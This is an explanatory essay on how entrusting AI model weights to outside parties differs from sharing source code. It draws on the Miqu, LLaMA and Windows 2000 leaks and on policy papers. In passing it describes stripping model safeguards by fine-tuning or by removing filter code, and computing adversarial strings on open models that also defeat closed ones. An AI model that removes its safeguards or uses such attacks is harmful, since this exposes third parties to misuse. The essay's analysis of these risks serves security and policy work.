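# How entrusting AI model weights to outside parties differs from sharing source code

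## What changes hands when code is shared and when weights are shared

Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and from which a working program is made. Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model turns input into output. Companies tend to guard both closely, but software firms have for decades let governments, customers and courts see secret code under controlled conditions. AI developers now face a similar request to put the weights of closed models on machines that others own. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret or entrusts only to chosen parties. Sharing source code is the obvious precedent, but the argument against relying on it is that weights can be used without further work, reveal little to a reader, cannot be recalled once they leak, and can readily be retrained for misuse.

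### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code in a language such as C or Rust. People can read this code, but a processor cannot run it until a program called a compiler translates it into binary instructions, known as machine code. Other tools then combine the machine code with libraries of existing code and package the result. Customers who buy software normally receive only this package, which runs but is very hard for people to read.

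A vendor can therefore show code without giving the product away. A reviewer who sees some of a large program's files lacks the rest, along with the build scripts and the exact versions of the libraries. Even a reviewer who sees everything on a screen cannot take a copy away. The reviewer leaves with knowledge, such as how a feature works or where a flaw lies. Vendors restrict access to that knowledge because a competitor or an attacker might pay well for it, but it is much less than a working copy.

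There are four usual ways of sharing secret code, each with its own purpose.

**Supervised reading** lets an outsider check code for hidden functions. The best-known case is Microsoft's Government Security Program, which began in 2003 with NATO and a Russian federal communications agency among its first members. Microsoft (2003) presented it as a way for governments to run their own security analyses of Windows. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003), participants could read the code through a licensed review tool but could not alter, recompile or disclose it. The ban on recompiling blocks the step that turns source code into a usable product. More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part through a read-only web portal and four secure "Transparency Centers", according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*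 page. Reviewers look mainly for backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft opens first Transparency Center in Europe* (2015) described the Brussels centre's purpose as letting European governments make sure that the software held no backdoors for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft also lists more routine uses, such as working out how a feature operates or confirming a suspected vulnerability.

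**Escrow** protects a customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product as promised. The vendor deposits an up-to-date copy of the source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer in either case.

A licensed copy of source code helps a partner build compatible products or support its own systems. Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative, launched in May 2001, licensed code to customers and partners on limited terms. According to Route Fifty, Austria's interior ministry was the first government agency to join the initiative's branch for public bodies.

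**Expert review in a lawsuit** helps settle a dispute, such as whether one company's program infringes another's patent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a template called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, with an optional class of protection just for source code. Under it, an expert may not be a past or current employee of either party or of a party's competitor, and may use the material only for that case. Judges can approve tighter terms. In a dispute summarised in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013), the plaintiff's reviewers had to work and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. They could not bring phones, and the court declined to let them make electronic copies.

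People who review source code in a reading room or during a lawsuit don't keep a copy. An escrow agent or a licensed partner does, and the owner relies mainly on the contract to protect the code. Even with a copy, the holder must build the software before running it.

### What a weights file holds

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Code called the architecture sets the order of the operations, and the weights supply the numbers. A weights file contains large tables of these numbers, each table labeled with its place in the calculation. It contains no instructions and no list of facts to look up. Training produced the numbers by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the model's output.

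To get answers out of the file, a holder needs inference code, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. For a language model, this program splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers, and does the multiplications and additions the architecture specifies to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

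*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that outside developers can easily write the inference code for that loop themselves, or have a chatbot write it, and that their code need not match the original developer's. A developer who shares the weights and architecture but withholds the inference code is therefore withholding little.

Sharing the weights leaves other parts of an AI system behind. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides a system into eight layers, including the weights, computing hardware, data, source code, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and operational controls and records. In a hosted service, a user's request passes through controls such as safety filters before it reaches the model, and the service keeps logs. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring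 meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The recipient gets whatever training put into the weights, but filters and monitoring stay in place only if the developer supplies them separately and the recipient leaves them switched on.

The size of the file follows from simple arithmetic. Each adjustable number is a parameter, and each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

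The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly work with 16 bits per parameter and may later round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which shrinks the file but loses some precision. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a cheap memory stick. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), the capacity of an ordinary portable drive. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the usual file at under 256 GB. That limit corresponds to 128 billion parameters at 16 bits, and a trillion-parameter model exceeds it even at 4 bits (500 GB). Larger models therefore take longer to copy, but their files are still easy to carry. A terabyte is very little data for a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop by the estimate of Bengio, Clare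 and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Someone who holds the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to alter its behaviour. Fine-tuning works like the original training but from a better starting point. The engineer gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and uses a standard procedure to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the engineer has new weights and in effect a new model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a general-purpose language model retrained on the lyrics of Stephen Sondheim's musicals to write in that style.

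### Neither source nor compiled program

Weights can look like a compiled program because they run, an automated process produced them from other material, and people cannot read them in any ordinary sense. A reader made this comparison in a comment on security technologist Bruce Schneier's 2024 blog post, *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. The commenter argued that weights are machine code, and that a company that publishes them as "open source" might as well call any free download open source.

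Weights differ from machine code, and resemble source code, in one respect, which is that people work on them directly when they want to make changes. A programmer who wants a different program normally changes a few lines of the source and compiles it again, which costs almost nothing, rather than editing the machine code. An engineer who wants a different model usually starts from the finished weights, because repeating the training could be very expensive and fine-tuning does not require the original data.

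Weights are a poor substitute for source code in other respects. Fine-tuning adjusts a model within its existing design. Changing the architecture or training a larger successor requires the training data and training code, which a holder cannot recover from the weights. Nobel and colleagues describe training as lossy compression, which permanently discards some of the data, and compare the result to a cake whose ingredients and baking method nobody can confidently recover. They contrast this with Apple, which could build its Darwin operating system on earlier open-source work because it had the source code as well as the compiled programs. They judge that even a brilliant outside engineer could not have used the weights of Meta's Llama 2 to build Llama 3.

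The training data and training code are closer to what programmers mean by source than the weights are, but the match is loose. Developers can reliably rebuild the binary of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, from its source. Retraining a model is much less predictable. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* page notes that even a model's creators find a training run hard to replicate, and Seger and colleagues add that outsiders who train the same design may arrive at different weights that perform just as well, or better.

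This became a public dispute in 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. The software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, but nobody had settled what that form was for AI. The OSI decided that it consists of the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The data itself may stay private where its owner cannot legally share it.

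Schneier called the definition terrible. He argued in November 2024 that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed, so a definition of open source that allows secret data makes no sense. He suggested "open weights" as an honest name for models released without their training data. Julien Sobrier, a product manager at the security firm Endor Labs, said in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that a model should be called "open" only if the whole chain is available, including the training set. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, objected that the line between data and code is too easy to cross in these systems to treat data as separate and let it remain proprietary.

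OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, replied in the comments under Schneier's post that the definition does not permit secret training data in the way Schneier described, because developers must release all the data they can legally share. OSI also rejects Schneier's premise, arguing that nobody programs an AI system in the conventional sense. The system acquires its abilities in training, and practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a finished model. Volunteers who helped draft the definition concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than access to the data did. OSI also worried that requiring the release of all training data would exclude medical AI, where privacy law often forbids passing on patient records.

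The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Schneier is asking what the developer made the model from, and his answer seems right, because two models with identical code and different data are different models. OSI is asking what an engineer needs in order to change the model. Fine-tuning largely supports its answer, although much depends on how anyone would test "substantially equivalent". For copies entrusted to named parties, this dispute is less useful than the point both sides accept, which is that weights alone are not source. OSI requires "open source weights" to come with the data information and code behind them, and its volunteers found that Llama 2, which Meta markets as open source, did not qualify.

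A government that reads Windows source code in a secure room learns part of how Windows is made but does not get a copy of the product. A customer that receives model weights has a working product it can adapt, though it learns little about how the developer made it.

### From API access to a full copy

Handing over the weights is only one way to let outsiders use a model. Bengio and colleagues list seven options, ranging from models that no outsider can access to models that anyone may download together with their data and code. Their list has no separate category for models that only chosen recipients may download. Seger and colleagues call this case "gated downloadable", and the table below includes it.

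| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Where the weights are | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Developer's machines | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Developer's machines | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Developer's machines | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | Developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
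| Entrusted copy | Run the model, and alter it unless something prevents that | A named party's machines | The first LLaMA (Meta), for approved researchers |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Anywhere | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | Anywhere | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | Anywhere | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

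API access means using a model over a network while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. If it offers fine-tuning this way, it can also inspect the examples customers submit, as Seger and colleagues note. The largest step in the table comes next, when the developer hands over the weights themselves and no longer has these powers automatically.

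Entrusted copies of weights differ in where they are kept and how they are protected. The weights may sit in a commercial data centre that serves many customers, or in the customer's own facility (on-premises deployment). The machine may stay connected to the developer or be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. A developer may also rely on confidential computing, hardware that keeps data and programs encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read them. White-box access is permission to examine a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. An auditor with this access may not need a copy, because the examination can take place on the developer's premises, much as a government reviewer reads Windows code in a Transparency Center.

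## The case for and against treating weights like source code

The debate over whether software practices suit model weights has mostly been about open-weight models. Much of the reasoning also applies to a copy provided to a single bank or ministry under contract. But some of it depends on malicious actors being able to get the weights as easily as anyone else, so it may not apply to such a copy.

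### The claim that weights are a different kind of thing

Seger and colleagues see a "disanalogy" between open-source software and open AI models. Publishing software tends to help defenders because many people read the code, someone reports a flaw, and the maintainers fix it. Seger and colleagues doubt that highly capable models work the same way, and they frame this doubt in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

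Their test comes from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied the publication of research that both attackers and defenders can use. Five things decide which side gains more:

- whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can absorb and apply it
- how many more people will work on defences after publication
- whether an effective fix exists
- how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it

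Software does well on this test. Attackers can often find flaws without the source code, so publishing it helps them little. A patch is fairly easy to write, usually removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues expect publishing capable models to help attackers more than defenders, and they give four reasons.

Whoever holds the weights can disable the model's safeguards and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. Some safeguards take almost no effort to remove. Deleting a single line of inference code removed the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

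Attackers who have a model's weights can also calculate which strings of characters will make it obey a harmful request, while those who only have API access have to guess. Strings that researchers calculated from open models also worked on closed ones, so sharing one model's weights can make other models easier to attack, even if their own weights never left the developer.

Models are also harder to repair than source code, because nobody understands the inner workings of advanced models well enough to trace every fault to its cause. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data, and developers may never remove them completely. Models also have trouble distinguishing malicious instructions hidden in a document from ordinary input.

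The last reason is that fixes to a model don't spread. A software patch normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes abilities. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and has good reason to keep the old version.

Weights and software differ less sharply when it comes to patching. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that users of open-source software fail to install patches more often than not, even where the licence requires it. Slow patching is an old problem, but users of weights have a new motive for refusing updates. Seger and colleagues call their overall conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model, the use and the components released, and because better defences may be developed.

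In interviews that VentureBeat published in December 2023, Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested where that motive comes from. A flaw in open-source software, such as an operating system, mostly harms the people who installed it, while the harm from open weights falls mostly on other people, such as the victims of scams that use faked identities. If Frase is right, the person who would have to install a fix for open weights is often not the person who suffers without it.

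*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, approaches the subject through theft rather than publication. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights would require the computing power, data and techniques used to train them. A thief would need only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

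None of this makes weights harder to guard than code. RAND thought weights were easier to guard than the architecture, which is a small amount of information that many employees need and an engineer can memorize. Few tasks require anyone to read the whole weights file, and terabytes are hard to move unnoticed.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and the techniques that improve models. Those techniques are found in source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a person could learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A reading room like the one Microsoft uses for Windows would therefore be a poor way to protect code that contains them, whereas a visitor who only looked at a weights file would learn nothing useful.

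Nobel and colleagues criticize the software analogy more broadly. Openness in software depends only on the source code, while developers can open or close each of an AI system's eight layers separately. The motives for openness also differ, and they read Meta's release of its Llama weights as partly an attempt to make Llama an industry standard and undercut rivals that charge for access. Developers also no longer decide alone, because chip designers, cloud companies, data owners and even electricity suppliers limit what anyone else can do with a model.

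The point about motives hardly matters for an entrusted copy, since a contract settles what each side gets. The point about other suppliers matters more, because a customer that has the weights of a very large model but no suitable chips can't run the model at a practical speed, and whoever provides the machines has some say over what happens on them.

On safety, Nobel and colleagues call the spread of weights the most acute risk of openness. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it, force bad actors to stop using it, or even warn every honest user about a flaw. But they don't conclude that weights should stay secret. They think the open-source maxim that enough readers will find any bug applies to AI "with equal force", and they see openness as a tool whose value depends on what a developer opens and why. Their critique is an argument against applying all the norms of open-source software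 to AI unchanged, which is a weaker claim than Seger and colleagues make.

### What survives when one customer has the copy

None of these writers sets the case out as a single argument, but together their points come to roughly this:

1. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.
2. That person can also strip out its safeguards, and perhaps add dangerous abilities, by further training.
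3. The developer can't take back a copy or make its holder install a repair, and many repairs are only partial anyway.
4. The model could do serious harm to third parties, and people who want to do that harm have no equally capable model available.
5. At least one holder wants to do that harm.

*Conclusion:* sharing the weights helps attackers more than defenders, and arrangements that are good enough for source code are not good enough for weights.

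Only the argument about malicious holders depends directly on public release. A million downloaders will include a few malicious ones, whereas a developer that entrusts copies to customers can choose them. The argument then applies only if a customer breaks the contract, an employee sells the file, or a thief steals it. Seger and colleagues expect leaks to be frequent, and cite the first LLaMA, which leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

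The more custodians there are, the likelier a leak becomes. Suppose each of *n* customers has the same chance *p* of losing its copy in a given year, and that their luck is independent. The chance that at least one copy gets out is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 20 customers independently had a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 33 per cent. The arithmetic is the same for source code in escrow, although a thief would still have to build the code before running it.

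A developer can recall a model more easily if it has given the weights to a single customer than if it has published them, because it knows who has the copy. It can warn the customer, require deletion and updates in the contract, and sue if the customer doesn't comply. But it has no technical means of enforcing these terms, and once a copy leaks, the developer is in the same position as if it had published the model.

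A single customer with an unprotected copy of a model's weights can run and retrain the model as easily as the general public could if the weights were public. The model's capacity for harm is also the same wherever the file is.

One disadvantage of entrusting weights to a body such as a ministry, rather than publishing them, is that the copy attracts hardly any of the outside researchers who look for flaws in public weights and sometimes fix them. Defenders therefore gain very little to offset the risk. Seger and colleagues use the differences between weights and source code to argue against publishing weights, but they accept that a developer may sometimes hand over a copy. They list restricted downloads for trusted auditors among their safer alternatives to open release.

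### The case that software experience carries over

*With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2024, notes that open-source software met similar doubts in the 1990s. The agency sees no reason for AI developers to restart that debate from scratch.

The most relevant precedent CISA offers is hacking tools. Security specialists have argued for decades over whether to publish programs that help companies test their defences but also help criminals break in. CISA reports a general consensus that publication does more good than harm, partly because many attackers will get hold of such tools anyway. This is a good answer to Frase, because a hacking tool, unlike an operating system, mostly harms people who never installed it, and the security community still favoured publishing.

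The argument's weakest point is its assumption that attackers will get the tool anyway. A competent programmer can write a program that scans networks for weaknesses, but very few groups can spend $78 million on training a model. The precedent therefore fits models that already have a freely available equivalent much better than it fits the leading closed models.

CISA sorts harms by whether the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, intends them. Some deployers want to cause harm, for instance by mounting cyberattacks or making sexual images of people without their consent. The agency accepts that they will get around many built-in protections, so it looks to other remedies, such as filtering the training data, supporting victims, and writing ordinary software that resists common kinds of attack. Other deployers want to avoid harm, like an infrastructure operator whose model turns out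 to have a security hole. They will cooperate with the developer, so familiar methods may work: designing the product to withstand common flaws, tracing where each component came from, and securing the sites that distribute components.

A customer that takes weights under contract will usually be one of the cooperative deployers, so by this division software practice suits entrusted copies better than public ones, as long as the entrusted copies stay where they should. But the agency makes a concession on inspection, judging that users who receive weights and training code without the training data have only a limited ability to understand, check for or mitigate a model's vulnerabilities.

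GitHub (2024), a platform where more than 100 million developers share code, compared weights with software more directly. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US telecommunications agency, had asked for views on open weights, and GitHub replied that weights are "akin to a compiled software library", a ready-made component in machine code that other programs can use. Once someone has built either one, copying it costs nothing, and people who could never have built it themselves can use it.

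That description is fair, but it weakens the case for treating weights like source code. If weights resemble the compiled library, the closest precedent for sharing them is selling software that customers install on their own machines, not letting outsiders read the Windows source under supervision. Vendors also have long experience with such sales, including with piracy.

GitHub also wanted regulators to evaluate whole systems rather than weights alone, because the tools a model can use, the filters around it and the user's intentions all affect what it does. It warned against focusing too narrowly on the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning, since developers can also make a closed model more capable by connecting it to other software. Nobel and colleagues, though they doubt the analogy, agree that two systems with identical weights can behave very differently. For an entrusted copy, this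 argument also gives a reason for caution, because the customer controls the surrounding system that could make the model safer.

GitHub also distinguished reckless use from malicious use. It saw no added risk from open weights when someone merely trusts a flawed model too much, but acknowledged some when the user is malicious. States can train their own models. Smaller groups and individuals may be unable to, so open weights could make a real difference to them. In 2024, however, a shortage of machine-learning skills limited how many could retrain a model. GitHub conceded that nobody can fully recall a released model, and proposed procedures for notifying users of a recall.

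GitHub and Nicolas Patry, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, objected to "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Engineers distrust it because secrets get out. Patry told VentureBeat that running a model carries the same risks as running any program, that regular security procedures apply, and that security usually comes from being open. GitHub gave the example of software flaws, which governments find harder to hoard for their own attacks when independent researchers keep finding them and getting them patched.

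The maxim doesn't fit weights as well as it fits code. It tells defenders not to depend on hiding how a defense works, whereas a developer that withholds weights is keeping other people from using a tool, which works only as long as they can't get one elsewhere. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because capable weights were freely available and people knew how to train more. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks, and thought it made sense for governments to regulate frontier models first. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, worried less about current models than about future ones.

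### Measuring what a copy adds

Falcon's remark turns on marginal risk, the harm that a release or leak adds to what people can already do with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around it. They accept much of the technical case for treating weights differently. Open models are easier to customise, run on the user's own hardware, escape the developer's monitoring, and stay out once they are out. In their view this leaves the size of the danger open, and anyone who alleges one should work through six steps:

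1. *Threat.* Say who would do what, by what method and with what resources.
2. *Existing risk.* Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. *Existing defences.* List what already holds it back, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. *Marginal risk.* Show what open models add. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing, for example.
5. *Ease of defence.* Work out how well new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
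6. *Uncertainty.* State the assumptions behind all of this.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. The first was automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws, and they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and they rated the marginal risk low. Their rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

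By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the result on a laptop or even a phone. Real incidents had already caused clear harm. Suppressing the underlying models was no longer feasible, although platforms could still act against the fine-tuned versions.

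Both ratings describe the models of February 2024, and they have aged less well than the questions they answer. The low rating in particular can't simply carry over to the far more capable models of 2026, because it depended on an assumption about what improvement would do.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks, which Kapoor's group scored as offering no evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't establish an increased risk by itself.

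Someone who shares Seger's view could reply that the burden of proof should depend on whether a mistake can be reversed. If nobody can recall the weights, evidence that emerges after the release comes too late to be much use. The method doesn't deal well with this objection, and its creators don't claim that it does. It leaves out risks that nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its dangers. It works well for testing a specific warning, but less well for deciding what to do when there is little evidence.

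The comparison has to change for an entrusted copy. If a bank already uses a model through an API, what matters is the harm that becomes possible once the weights are in the bank's own data centre. The likely culprit is a thief or a dishonest employee rather than the bank. Kapoor and colleagues allow for comparisons of this kind, and warn against assuming that API safeguards work well. They also note that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones it is running and might help the developer with monitoring. The developer has no such help when the bank runs the model itself.

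The value of stolen weights also depends on which models the thief could download freely. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that gap holds, stealing a leading model would put the thief ahead for about three months, and a stolen copy of last year's model would be worth very little. This is probably the best argument for guarding older models less strictly. It is a weak argument for the newest models, which have no open equivalent. The estimate also averages over general ability, so closed models could have a longer lead in the few skills that matter for serious harm.

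OpenAI and Meta have moved in opposite directions on openness since 2024. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI may have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company released an open-weight model that August. Mark Zuckerberg, who had called open-source AI the path forward in 2024, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nobel and colleagues, who report both statements, also complain that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. These statements of business strategy and government policy do little to settle whether the analogy between weights and source code is sound.

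### Where the views part

A third view is that both camps assume whoever has the machine has the weights, and that engineers could change this. If hardware protections such as confidential computing let a customer run a model without being able to read or copy it, the developer keeps much of the control it would have when serving the model through an API.

That leaves five points in dispute:

- **Running.** For RAND, a thief with the weights has nearly everything. GitHub agrees that weights are ready to use, but regards them as one part of a system whose other parts do much to determine the harm.
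- **Inspection.** Nobel and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to find flaws in AI as it does in software. CISA doubts that users can do much of this without the training data.
- **Recall.** Nobody claims that a developer can retrieve a leaked copy. The disagreement is over how much worse this is than the software world's long tail of unpatched machines, and over how far a contract with a named customer makes up for it.
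- **Retraining.** Seger and colleagues think a holder can undo the developer's safeguards. GitHub doesn't deny it, but thinks that scarce skills limit the number of people who could, and that regulators should worry about more than this one risk.
- **Custody.** If a copy on someone else's premises is likely to leak sooner or later, the arguments against publication apply to it almost in full. If guards, contracts or hardware can hold it, they mostly don't. RAND's observation that most uses of a model never require reading the whole file gives the hardware camp something to work with.

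## Whether holding the weights means holding the capability

The French AI company Mistral has lost control of both weights and source code. In January 2024 an employee of one of its customers leaked a model, and in May 2026 hackers took about 450 of its code repositories, the folders in which programmers keep a project's files. Comparing what people did with the weights and the code is a reasonable test of RAND's view that a thief who has the weights needs little else, though an imperfect one, because the weights were posted free on a public website while the hackers offered the code to a single buyer.

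### A model that strangers could run at once

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few chosen customers, so the leak came from a copy it had entrusted to one of them.

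The employee leaked a quantised version, meaning one with its parameters rounded to fewer bits. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. The files miqudev offered in *miqu-1-70b* were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, or about 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits for each of the 70 billion parameters. A 16-bit version, which would take up 140 GB, doesn't seem to have leaked.

Rounding the weights did little harm to the model's performance. Within days of the leak, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in users' first tests the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most measures. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher.

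In *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, the user Nexesenex (2024) ran the smallest file on 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. It got 86.5 per cent right. Nexesenex dated the run 29 January, a day after the leak, but the date is probably approximate because so many of the tests share a time stamp.

Nexesenex then rounded the parameters again to make versions for graphics cards with 48, 36, 24 and 16 GB of memory. The smaller two sizes are common in gaming computers, so someone with a gaming computer could run the model and keep most of its quality. The version for 16 GB cards scored 78.1 per cent on HellaSwag in February, and a better rounding method raised that to 80.6 per cent in March. On 313 questions from MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, the March version scored about 42 per cent against 47 per cent for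 the leaked file, though that is too few questions to measure a five-point gap precisely.

Users didn't need new software either. Second State wrote in *miqu 1 70b* that people who already had its LlamaEdge program only had to download the model file, because the program supported the model's input format. Second State was advertising its own product, but other free programs could run the file too.

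Some users modified the model. One expanded the rounded numbers back into 16-bit format, which can't restore the lost precision but does suit the standard fine-tuning tools. Someone then fine-tuned that expanded copy to make *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, which has a reported score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The user wolfram made a larger model, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, by interleaving layers of the leaked model with layers of another 70-billion-parameter model, and warned on its page that it came from a leaked asset and had no licence.

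That merged model was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, with instructions for running it in a single command. It had five downloads in the preceding month. The model was as capable as it had ever been, but by then anyone could download much better ones, so hardly anyone wanted it.

### Code that its holders tried to sell

The theft of May 2026 began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in TanStack, a free collection of tools for building user interfaces. The code stole passwords and access keys from developers who installed the tools. Mistral (2026) found that the attack had reached one developer's device and led to the release of poisoned versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. The poisoned versions stayed online for a few hours. Mistral's notice covers only those packages and reports no effect on its wider infrastructure.

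TeamPCP then advertised about 5 GB of Mistral's code for $25,000 or a reasonable offer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the group would publish everything for free if it found no buyer within a week. Mistral acknowledged that the hackers had compromised a code management system but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories.

Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* printed some of the repository names, including "mistral-inference-internal", "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". TeamPCP offered no sample, and at that point nothing public showed that the files were genuine. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, the hackers also took training data. TechRadar instead describes code used for training, which fits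 the repository names better.

If the names are accurate, a buyer could have searched the code for security flaws and forgotten passwords, learned what Mistral was building for particular clients, and studied its engineering methods. The buyer could also have used the inference code with models whose weights Mistral already publishes. But to get a working copy of one of Mistral's closed models, the buyer would still have had to train one or steal the weights as well.

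Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported that a forum post four months later, on 17 September, offered Mistral's source code for sale again, and that Mistral denied anyone had broken in. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, thought the code looked a lot like what leaked in May. If it was the same code, somebody still saw it mainly as something to sell. This is only weak evidence that the code was useless, since a competitor or spy who had found a use for it would keep quiet.

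The security company CrowdSec was in a similar position. CrowdSec (2026) confirmed in September that its private code had leaked in May, very probably also through TanStack, and explained why it wasn't very worried. It said the code works only with CrowdSec's own data and tools, most of it had changed significantly since May, and the company's strength lies in its large network of users, which nobody can copy from a repository. CrowdSec had an obvious interest in playing down the leak, but its reasons are sound and would apply to many online services. They don't apply to weights, because the Mistral model needed no connection to Mistral, and later improvements to Mistral's products didn't make the leaked version worse.

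### LLaMA and Windows 2000

The best-known leak of weights came in early 2023, when someone posted a link on 4chan to one of the copies of the first LLaMA that Meta had shared with researchers. Meta had not trained LLaMA as a chatbot, so it tended to continue a user's text rather than answer it. Even so, within about a week the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Other developers built on it, and wolfram's page credits it for the compressed version of the merged Mistral model. The software written for LLaMA thus made the next leaked model easier to run. Meta itself released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023.

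The closest comparison for source code is the Windows 2000 leak, which also started with a partner's copy. In February 2004, part of the source code for Windows 2000 and the older Windows NT 4.0 appeared on file-sharing networks. Traces in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a company that had licensed the code from Microsoft to help customers run Windows programs on Unix systems. Within days, someone who had read the code published a flaw in how Internet Explorer 5 handled images, which Microsoft had already fixed in a later version. A US court eventually gave a two-year prison sentence to a man who had sold copies of the code.

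People who downloaded the Windows code could read it, and at least one of them found a flaw, but too much was missing for them to build Windows 2000 from it. People who downloaded LLaMA had a working model as soon as they had a program to load it.

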